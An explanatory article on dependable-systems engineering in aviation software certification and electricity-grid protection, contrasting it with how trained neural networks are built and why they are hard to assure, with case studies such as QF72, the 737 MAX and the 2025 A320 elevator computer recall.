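# Dependable-systems engineering in aviation and grid control, and why learning-based AI was built without it

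## What makes a system dependable, and how does a trained network differ from ordinary software?

Dependable-systems engineering is the discipline of building computer-based systems whose failure could kill people or black out a region, and of showing before they enter service that such failures will be rare enough. Aviation and electricity grids are two of the fields where it is most developed. A flight-control computer, or a relay that disconnects a damaged power line, follows logic that engineers wrote to meet written requirements. Most of what people now call AI is built differently. Its developers choose a general-purpose formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts them until the formula's output matches a large body of examples. Some critics conclude that AI developers set the older methods aside. Whether that is fair depends on what those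 methods demand and whether a formula fitted this way could have met the demands.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Its second definition, which works better as a test, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability covers availability (the system is ready when needed), reliability (it keeps working), safety (it causes no catastrophe), integrity and maintainability. These properties can conflict. For example, a train that stops at every doubtful signal is very safe but often unavailable.

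### Where the field came from

Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace dependable computing to 1834, when the science writer Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate computers (then people), preferably working by different methods. The first electronic computers, in the 1940s and 1950s, had such unreliable parts that their builders duplicated circuits and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a majority vote. In 1967 Avižienis combined this masking of broken parts with ways to detect, diagnose and recover from faults, and called the result a fault-tolerant system. During the 1970s Brian Randell and others extended fault tolerance from broken hardware to mistakes in software.

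The vocabulary of dependability took longer to settle. In 1980 the International Federation for Information Processing formed its Working Group 10.4 on dependable computing, and a joint committee with the American engineering society IEEE set out to agree on terms. Jean-Claude Laprie published a first synthesis in 1985. A 1992 book added security to the attributes of dependability, and the 2004 taxonomy, which Carl Landwehr co-wrote, clarified how the two relate.

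By the turn of the century, the main causes of failure had shifted to design faults and human mistakes. In the figures that Avižienis and colleagues collected for transaction-processing and telephone-switching computers, design faults accounted for about 60 percent of failures and internal physical faults for about 10 percent. In airliners and the telephone network, mistakes by the people operating the system were the leading cause, at 40 to 50 percent. The rise of design faults matters because a design mistake, unlike a worn-out part, is present in every copy of a machine.

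### From fault to failure

Engineers in this field distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from what it should be, in a way that people or other systems can observe from outside. An error is an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years.

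A hypothetical autopilot illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. Crews normally enter altitudes in feet, but the software also accepts metres, which controllers in some countries use, and should convert them by multiplying by 3.28. The programmer typed 3.82 instead. This wrong constant is the fault, and it stays dormant on flights where everyone works in feet, because the conversion never runs. Then a controller clears the aircraft to 10,000 metres, the crew enter the figure, and the program stores a target of 38,200 feet instead of 32,800. The wrong stored altitude is the error. It has had no visible effect outside the computer yet, and a simple check against the aircraft's maximum altitude might still catch it. If nothing does, the failure occurs when the autopilot commands a climb to a level 5,400 feet too high.

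Wrong numbers of this kind have caused real losses. According to preliminary US Air Force findings reported in Aviation Week's *Air Force cites bad Centaur software in Milstar loss*, an incorrect parameter in the attitude-control software of a rocket's upper stage left an $800 million communications satellite in a useless orbit.

The chain also repeats from one component to the next, because a failed component's wrong output is a fault for the component that receives it. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the accident to Qantas flight 72 on 7 October 2008, describes such a sequence. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, altitude and attitude, began sending intermittent wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the data for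 angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) by pitching the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

The ATSB had already reported in an interim account that the reference unit did not detect its own bad data and that the flight computers did not filter spikes in that specific situation. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* adds that when Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes from a reference unit. The accident therefore combined a failure in one unit with an existing design fault in another. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, and that the manufacturer then redesigned the algorithm. The investigators never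 established what set off the spikes, but they were able to find the logic that let them through, and Airbus could replace it.

A program can also fail while meeting its specification exactly, because the specification left something out. The 2004 taxonomy still classifies this as a failure.

### Three strategies on a map of four states

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) places the classic defences on a diagram with four states: OK, Error, Safe Failure and Unsafe Failure. Each defence acts on a different transition between these states.

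Fault avoidance is meant to keep the system from ever leaving OK. For the autopilot, it would mean having a second engineer check the constant against the written requirement, or running tests that exercise the metric setting. Fault tolerance allows for the system sometimes entering Error and returns it to OK before the service suffers. For example, a second computer running software from a separate team could also convert the altitude, and a mismatch would block the command. Failure management is used where fault tolerance is missing or unsuccessful. It moves the system from Error into Safe Failure, as when the autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm and the crew fly by hand, and provides a way back to OK. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a failed train that stops and is taken out of service. They use "resilience" for recovery from Unsafe Failure, as when a railway revises its signalling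 after a crash. The classical approach treats resilience as a last resort.

All of these have preconditions that matter a great deal for AI. Fault avoidance requires engineers to understand the design thoroughly. Fault tolerance needs requirements clear enough for a monitor to recognise an error, and redundant parts that fail independently. Three computers loaded with the same mistyped constant would all vote for the same wrong value, 38,200 feet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components together. Failure management needs a safe state that the system can enter when something fails. A train has one because it can stop, but an aircraft in mid-flight mostly does not.

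### Hazard, risk and assurance

Designers of a critical system start from the harm it could cause and work backwards. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as an aircraft leaving its cleared altitude without the crew's knowledge. Risk combines how severe the harm is with how often it occurs, so for a given severity, designers limit the risk by bounding the frequency.

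How low the bound must be depends partly on society. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies expert committee, defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and calls a system safe when its risk is below that level. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between airline and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any passenger would now. The committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

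Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that a system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated bound. A good operating record is not enough to justify that claim. The flight computers of the A330 and A340 caused only one known pitch-down of this kind in 28 million hours, yet the fault was there throughout and the record did not reveal it. For the most critical functions, aviation's target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a new system for long enough to confirm that. Classical assurance therefore also requires engineers to explain how the system works, which hazards it presents, what removes or contains each of them, and how they know that the finished product matches the explanation.

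Bloomfield and Rushby apply the distinction to AI quite strictly. They welcome recent work on making AI-based systems more reliable and consider much of it successful, but they do not count it as assurance because it does not justify a claim that failures will stay below some bound. A system may well be safer than its developers can prove, but the unproven safety is of limited use to someone deciding whether to put passengers on board.

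### How a network gets its numbers

Machine learning is about as old as fault-tolerant computing. In 1957, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an artificial neural network that could learn to recognise patterns. The technique became dominant only in this century, with large data sets and fast computers.

Either ordinary software or a trained network can produce an overspeed warning, which sounds when an aircraft flies faster than its structure allows. In ordinary software, an engineer writes a rule that sounds the warning if airspeed exceeds 340 knots. That number comes from calculations of the loads the airframe can bear, and anyone who doubts it can look up those calculations, change the number, and predict exactly what the change will do.

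The learned version starts from recordings, thousands of moments in flight, each with an airspeed and a label: 1 where the warning should sound, 0 where it should not. The smallest possible network computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wv + b))

where v is the airspeed in knots, p is an output between 0 and 1, and w and b are the parameters, the numbers that training will set. The warning sounds when p exceeds one half. At the start w and b are arbitrary and the outputs are useless. A loss function scores how useless. One common choice charges −ln(p) for an example with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for an example with label 0, so that where a warning is due, an output of 0.99 costs 0.01 and an output of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training procedure works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss on these training data. It moves every parameter a little in the direction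 that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose training stops at w = 0.5 and b = −169.3. The output then crosses one half at 169.3 / 0.5 = 338.6 knots, a threshold nobody chose. If the recordings contain no speeds between 337 and 341 knots, every threshold in that gap sorts all the examples correctly, so the data give no reason to prefer 340.

Developers next test the network on held-out data, examples they kept out of training, to see whether it has learned something general or merely fits its training examples. The result estimates how often the network will be wrong on similar cases. If a kind of case is missing from both the training data and the test data, the test won't show how the network handles it.

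Practical networks differ from this one mainly in size. They take in whole images or texts, pass them through many layers of such units, and contain millions or billions of parameters. Training rarely reaches zero loss, and the National Academies committee points out that even zero loss on the training data guarantees nothing about new inputs. Mathematical guarantees exist, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. The committee compares a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is imprecise because one figure counts mistakes per image and the other describes a subsystem that may contain its own checks. The committee also cites networks with error rates below 3 percent. But the two rates it compares differ by a factor of fifty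 million, so the gap is still large after allowing for these differences.

Faults are also harder to locate in a larger network. For a learned component, the data take the place of the specification, as the National Academies committee explains, and that specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. If the little network warns at 338.6 knots, the fault might be a gap in the recordings, a wrong label, or the developers' decision to stop training when they did. An engineer can at least work backwards to the threshold because that network has only two parameters, but when a network with a billion parameters fails, there may be no line or number that anyone could point to as the mistake.

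### What "non-causal parameters" means

Non-causal parameters are fitted numbers that encode statistical associations in the training data. Individually, they do not represent a cause in the world, a requirement, a physical law or a designer's reason. The figure 340 represents a fact about metal and air, whereas the values of w and b summarise which speeds went with which labels in a set of recordings. Every parameter still helps produce the output, and in that sense is as causal as any line of code. Changing w, for example, changes the speed at which the warning sounds.

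This hardly matters when airspeed is the only input. But if the network also receives altitude, and nearly all the overspeeds in the recordings happened during descent, below 15,000 feet, then low altitude predicts warnings and training will tend to give it weight. The network can then score very well on held-out flights of the same kind but warn too late when an aircraft overspeeds at 24,000 feet.

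Researchers have seen this pattern in practice. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a chest X-ray classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on hospital watermarks that happened to appear with certain diagnoses. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. It also describes a trained controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after the organisers altered the track slightly.

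Networks may still contain more than surface correlations. Researchers who study the insides of trained language models have found states that resemble a model of the world, and signs of planning ahead. *TRACE* (2026) accepts these findings and makes a narrower claim, which seems right, that training neither requires nor certifies causal meaning, and that any structure that does emerge is not in a form anyone can check.

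Conventional engineering also uses numbers fitted to data. A flight computer may hold a table of lift coefficients that came from wind-tunnel measurements rather than theory. But each entry has a stated meaning, the lift coefficient at a particular angle and speed, so an engineer can check it by repeating the measurement. A single weight in a large network usually has no such meaning, so an engineer can't check it in this way.

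The practical disadvantage appears in conditions that nobody has recorded. DNV (2018), a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy installations, describes using causal and physics-based knowledge to learn from severe accidents that have not happened. An engineer who knows why the limit is 340 knots can calculate what it should be for an aircraft with a damaged wing. The values of w and b don't help with that unless the training data already includes recordings of damaged aircraft in flight.

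## What must aircraft software show before it may fly?

An airliner's nose rises or falls when its elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, tilt. On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a set of computers, which move the elevators. If the computers tilted the elevators all the way at cruising speed, the aircraft could break up in the air. Before delivering such an aircraft to an airline, the manufacturer must convince a regulator that this will practically never happen. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

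Under the American rule, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an acceptable way to show compliance, though manufacturers may propose another. Most follow industry standards that both regulators recognise. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A covers the safety analysis, and DO-178C covers the software.

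### Grading each failure

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as controlling pitch, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, gave a wrong result or activated without a command. The effect depends on the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew would notice. For example, a sluggish elevator may be deadly just above a runway but only a nuisance at 35,000 feet.

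The FAA sorts the effects of failures into five classes. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure would greatly reduce safety margins, kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the pilots, or overload the pilots so badly that they could no longer do their job reliably. A major failure would significantly reduce safety margins and may injure people, and a minor one would cause slight extra work or discomfort. Failures in the fifth class have no effect on safety.

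An elevator that swings to its limit without a command clearly belongs in the top class. The sensing used for pitch control can be just as critical. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative assessment of an automated landing system, which rates a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic but a camera's failure to detect the runway as only major. In that design, the camera software does not operate the controls, and conventional systems monitor its output.

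The grade then sets a maximum rate for the failure and a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. For each level, DO-178C sets the number of objectives the software's developers must meet.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
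| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one failure in a billion hours, originally came from dividing an acceptable accident rate among the failures that could cause an accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, system failures should cause fewer than one accident per ten million flight hours. Assuming a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause an accident, each must occur less than once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure from the regulator's definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. A successful modern type may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the rate has to be around one in a billion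 hours.

Regulators treat these numbers as approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. It also generally considers a calculation insufficient evidence on its own, because the inputs are too uncertain, and expects engineering judgement as well.

### Making sure one broken part is not enough

Under ARP4754B, engineers start with what the aircraft must do, divide that among systems, and divide each system into hardware and software items. At every step they write requirements and check that these are the right ones (validation). They then work back up from the items to the whole aircraft, checking that what they built meets the requirements (verification). ARP4761A supplies the methods, the best known being fault trees, for calculating whether the design meets its target failure rates.

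Suppose a pitch computer has two channels. The command channel calculates where the elevators should go, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation and disconnects the computer if the results differ. The elevators then swing to their limit only if the command channel goes wrong when the monitor has already failed. A fault tree joins these two failures with an AND gate, and the engineer multiplies their probabilities.

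Suppose the command channel's hardware malfunctions once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The monitor fails once in a million hours, but silently, so it may already have failed when the aircraft needs it. If a test every 100 hours would reveal the failure, the chance that the monitor has failed at any given moment is at most 100 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴. Multiplying that by the command channel's 10⁻⁵ gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the target. Testing only every 10,000 hours would give 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could stay hidden must be no more than one in a thousand.

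The multiplication is only valid if the two failures are independent. Suppose both channels share a power supply, and once in ten million hours a fault in it corrupts the command channel and stops the monitor. The rate is then back up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, however reliable the channels are. ARP4761A therefore includes common-cause analysis. Engineers inspect each zone of the aircraft for things placed too close together, such as both channels' wiring running beneath a galley that might leak. They also consider what else could affect both channels, including outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance.

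The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The designers would therefore have to separate the channels even if the shared power supply had a low failure rate.

Identical software can also make every computer fail at once. Airbus dealt with this on the A320 by using two kinds of flight computer, from different suppliers and with different processors. Two elevator aileron computers normally move the elevators, and if both fail, spoiler elevator computers can take over. Separate teams also wrote the programs for the command and monitor channels. On the 777, Boeing used three different processors and compilers in each primary flight computer but ran the same source program on all of them. This protects against faults in the processors and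 compilers but not against a mistake in the program. It is disputed how independent failures in separately written programs are.

The architecture can also change the level that a component needs. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complicated function it checks meets only level C. This suits functions where a wrong output is dangerous but losing the function is tolerable, and it works only if the monitor can recognise a wrong output.

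### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to the failure condition, here the elevators going hard over, and so to the whole system. Engineers can estimate how often a resistor or a pump will fail from records of thousands of others wearing out. A program does not wear out, and it fails only if a flight triggers one of its dormant faults. DO-178C therefore states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not enter a failure rate in a fault tree based on that level.

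The level determines how hard developers must look for mistakes. The FAA explains that engineers could once test simple systems exhaustively, but complex systems have too many states for that. Developers instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

At level A, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives. At level B, it requires this for only 18 of the 69. The two highest levels therefore differ more in who does the checking than in the number of tasks. The two objectives that apply only at level A are a demanding measure of test coverage and a check on any machine code the compiler added that cannot be traced to a line of the program.

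Meeting 71 objectives does not by itself show that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate level C with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and level D with 10⁻³, but they call all such allocations speculative. They think the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the method. That record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, including testing, redundancy and incident investigation, but it doesn't show what each objective contributes.

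### One requirement, its code and its tests

DO-178C requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to be able to follow the links in both directions. In the pitch computer, one such set of links might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | A faulty pitch computer shall give up control of the elevators. |
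| Software requirement | The program shall hand over to the standby computer if its two channels disagree by more than 1 degree in flight, or if the power monitor reports a fault. |
| Code | `hand_over = (disagree && airborne) \|\| power_fault;` |
| One of the tests | In flight, with no power fault and the channels 2 degrees apart, the program hands over. |

The condition "in flight" is there because start-up tests on the ground make the channels disagree on purpose.

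Developers can follow the links forwards to check that they have implemented and tested everything they promised, and backwards to see why each line of code exists. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), some of whom work at Airbus, explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that developers must be able to show that each line implements a stated requirement. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly. The reason is that nobody has assessed what such code might do in flight.

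The tests come from the requirements. To check whether there are enough tests, developers measure structural coverage, how much of the program the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, every decision must also have come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

Write A for "the channels disagree", B for "airborne" and C for "power fault", so that the decision becomes (A and B) or C. Trying every combination takes eight tests, and the number doubles with each further condition, so a decision with ten conditions would need 1,024. Modified condition/decision coverage asks for much less. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Four tests are enough here:

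| Test | A: disagree | B: airborne | C: power fault | Hands over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different outcomes, so A independently affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. If the programmer had typed "or" where "and" belongs, the program would hand over during FTF, which is normal flight, and the tester would see the mistake. If the programmer had forgotten the power fault, TFT would reveal the omission.

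These four tests can still miss a serious error. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes A and (B or C). All four tests pass, and a coverage tool would report complete coverage, yet the program ignores a power fault whenever the channels agree. A tester who reads the requirement would probably try a power fault on its own and catch the mistake. For this reason, DO-178C has testers derive their tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage, to see what the tests left out.

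The layout of a program also matters, a subject Heimdahl (2014) studied in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*. If the programmer calculates "A and B" on one line and combines the result with C on the next, three tests (TTF, FTT and TFF) are enough for full coverage. A program that omitted A would pass all three, yet it would hand over control of the elevators at every take-off.

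Measuring coverage is also a good way to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. For example, if a programmer has left in a routine that freezes the elevators for a ground test, and it isn't in the requirements, no requirement-based test will trigger it and the coverage report will show that it never ran. The developers then have to find out whether they missed a test, forgot to write down a requirement or should delete the code.

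All this is laborious. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out five steps by which a regulator or analyst can check a coverage claim without a software tool. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports an industry survey in which many developers thought the requirement was difficult and exorbitantly expensive to meet. It attributes some of the difficulty to how little had been published on the subject.

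### Proof, and a shorter list of questions

Tests cover only some of a program's possible runs, but for some kinds of error a computer can check them all. A static analyser examines a program without running it and works out the range of values each variable could take. For example, if a program divides by airspeed and the analyser establishes that airspeed is always between 60 and 400 knots on that line, division by zero is impossible. If the analyser can't rule out zero, it raises an alarm, which may be false because the calculated ranges are deliberately too wide.

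In 2003 Patrick Cousot's group in Paris used an analyser called Astrée to check the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, which had 132,000 lines of C code. In an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC, Astrée proved that no input could cause a run-time error such as division by zero, a number too large for its storage or a read beyond the end of a table. Testing could not have established this for every input. But the proof covers only errors that can be detected without reference to the program's purpose. Astrée would not flag an autopilot that converts metres to feet using 3.82 instead of 3.28, because the wrong factor does not cause a run-time error.

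Researchers have also asked whether regulators could replace the long list of objectives with a few properties that the finished software must have. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one such scheme, the Overarching Properties, proposed as a basis for future American aircraft certification. The first property, intent, is that the specification correctly and completely captures what the system has to do. The second, correctness, is that the program does what the specification describes. The third, innocuity, is that nothing in the program beyond the requirements can do unacceptable harm.

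For the pitch computer, intent would fail if the specification omitted the power fault, correctness would fail if the programmer misplaced the brackets, and innocuity would fail if the leftover ground-test routine could run in flight. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate innocuity with a program that needs a few trigonometric functions but includes the entire library containing them.

The scheme would let developers use new methods as long as they showed these properties. But somebody must judge whether the argument is good enough, which is harder than checking whether a developer has completed a listed task. All three properties also take as given the safety requirements from the hazard assessment.

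### Where the 737 MAX went wrong

Boeing added a function to the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface to which the elevators are attached. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a single sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

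The process failed at the hazard assessment. Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The real crews faced several alarms at once while the nose kept dropping.

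Because the function was graded as major, it could rely on one sensor, since the ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures. The software met its requirements. More coverage or a better static analyser would have confirmed that the program matched its specification, but the aircraft would still have been unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore list this case among failures caused by unexpected interactions within a system, such as those between a sensor, a program and a crew, and note that the FAA grounded the fleet in 2019–2020.

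In response, the US Congress passed a law in 2020 instructing the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to rescue the aircraft must verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may have to confirm their opinion in a simulator. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake, so assessing how pilots will respond, the step that failed on the 737 MAX, still depends on judgement, though that judgement is now better documented.

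### What happens when a fault reaches service

Flying is very safe. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. These figures include accidents from all causes, so they are only weak evidence of how safe the software is.

Part of this safety comes from what happens after certification. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents promptly, and investigators look for causes even when nobody was hurt. If they find an unsafe condition, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or replace something, and no one may fly an affected aircraft without complying. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

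On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command. The autopilot corrected the drop after four to five seconds, and the event probably happened while control was switching between the elevator aileron computers, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew received minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary report, as relayed in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes 22 injuries*.

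Airbus suspected the newest version of the elevator aileron computer, L104. On 28 November it told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, and EASA and the FAA both made this compulsory the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which has since replaced the agency's emergency order, restates the danger that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to make the change before the next flight after 29 November. Until then they could make at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

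Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* explains that the fix for newer aircraft was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change, at an estimated three hours' work and $255 in labour each. Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the fix, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

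The speed depended on record-keeping. Airbus could identify the affected computers by part number and the affected aircraft by configuration, and it could return to an earlier software version that had a service history.

Airbus attributed the problem to intense solar radiation that may have corrupted flight-control data. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre, likewise considers a particle strike the most likely trigger. A high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or back. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, offers an explanation from experience of how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to this.

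Aircraft computers with several channels can usually outvote a flipped bit, and software can add further protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. Airbus had released no further details about L104, but Daniels guesses that it introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of this kind.

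If he is right, structural coverage would not have found the fault, because it measures how much of the existing code the tests have run, and the fault would be missing protective code. The engineers would have had to notice the omission earlier, when they asked what a flipped bit could do to the new function. The American investigation was still open in May 2026, and in July EASA described the computer's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor.

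## How is an electricity grid kept running when parts of it fail?

An electricity grid has to keep supplying power while lightning, falling trees and worn-out equipment disable parts of it. Nobody can take it out of service for a few hours, as airlines could with an affected A320 while mechanics changed its software.

A grid has two levels. The transmission network carries bulk power from power stations to substations near towns, at up to 400,000 volts (400 kV) in much of Europe. It is a mesh, so power usually has several routes to each substation. Distribution networks then deliver the power to homes and businesses at lower voltages. Most of their lines, called feeders, branch like a tree, so each customer has only one route at a time. When a feeder fails, perhaps a few thousand customers lose power until a crew repairs it or connects them to a neighbouring feeder. When a transmission line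 fails, its power shifts instantly to other lines, and if those fail too, a whole region can lose power.

### Control in milliseconds, seconds and minutes

Protective relays act fastest. A relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and, if it detects a short circuit, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment. If a tree falls against a transmission line, for example, current flows through the tree into the ground. The current may be many times its normal value and can wreck equipment. Grid engineers call this a fault, a narrower meaning than the word has in computing. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2011) defines high-speed protection as clearing the fault within six cycles of the alternating current, a tenth of a second on North America's 60-hertz grid.

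Automatic controls at power stations act within seconds. If a large station shuts down, the remaining generators have to supply its share. This slows their rotation, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. A governor on each generator then lets in more steam or water. With a typical setting on a 50-hertz grid, a fall of 0.1 hertz makes a generator raise its output by 4 percent of its capacity. If the frequency still drops to about 49 hertz, relays in continental Europe start disconnecting blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied.

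Voltage needs separate control because it can be too high in one town and too low in another. The main tool is reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many generators can do either automatically. A lightly loaded high-voltage line also supplies reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

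Control-room operators respond to failures over a period of minutes. Their software collects measurements from the substations, sounds alarms and calculates what might go wrong next. The operators can then start a power station, reroute power or, as a last resort, cut off some customers.

### Backing up the protection

Utilities install relays at both ends of a transmission line. A distance relay divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a short circuit is. If the short circuit is near the far end, this estimate can't show whether it is on the line or just beyond it. Many lines therefore have a communications link between the relays at the two ends. Important lines often have a second set of relays, and some utilities give that set its own battery and communications link.

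A breaker can also jam. Costello's *Fly Safe and Level*, a white paper from the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, compares two kinds of backup for this. Local backup opens the neighbouring breakers in the same substation, and power keeps flowing through the rest of the network. Remote backup relies on relays one substation away. In Costello's example, it takes four lines out of service and stops all power transfer across that part of the network.

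Utilities spend less on protecting feeders because less depends on each one. An overcurrent relay disconnects the feeder when the current exceeds a set value, fuses protect the side branches, and a slower relay upstream provides backup. This backup does not cover every fault. A three-phase feeder may have a relay for each phase and a separate ground relay for current leaking to earth. Costello points out that engineers must set the phase relays above the current that customers normally draw. If customers normally draw 400 amperes, for example, the phase relays might trip at 600. A broken wire on dry soil may carry only 100 amperes, so if the ground relay has failed, the wire could stay live.

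### Preparing for the next loss

Transmission operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its operating limits after losing any one major component, such as a line, transformer or generator. They have to meet it before anything fails, because power shifts to the remaining lines faster than anyone can respond.

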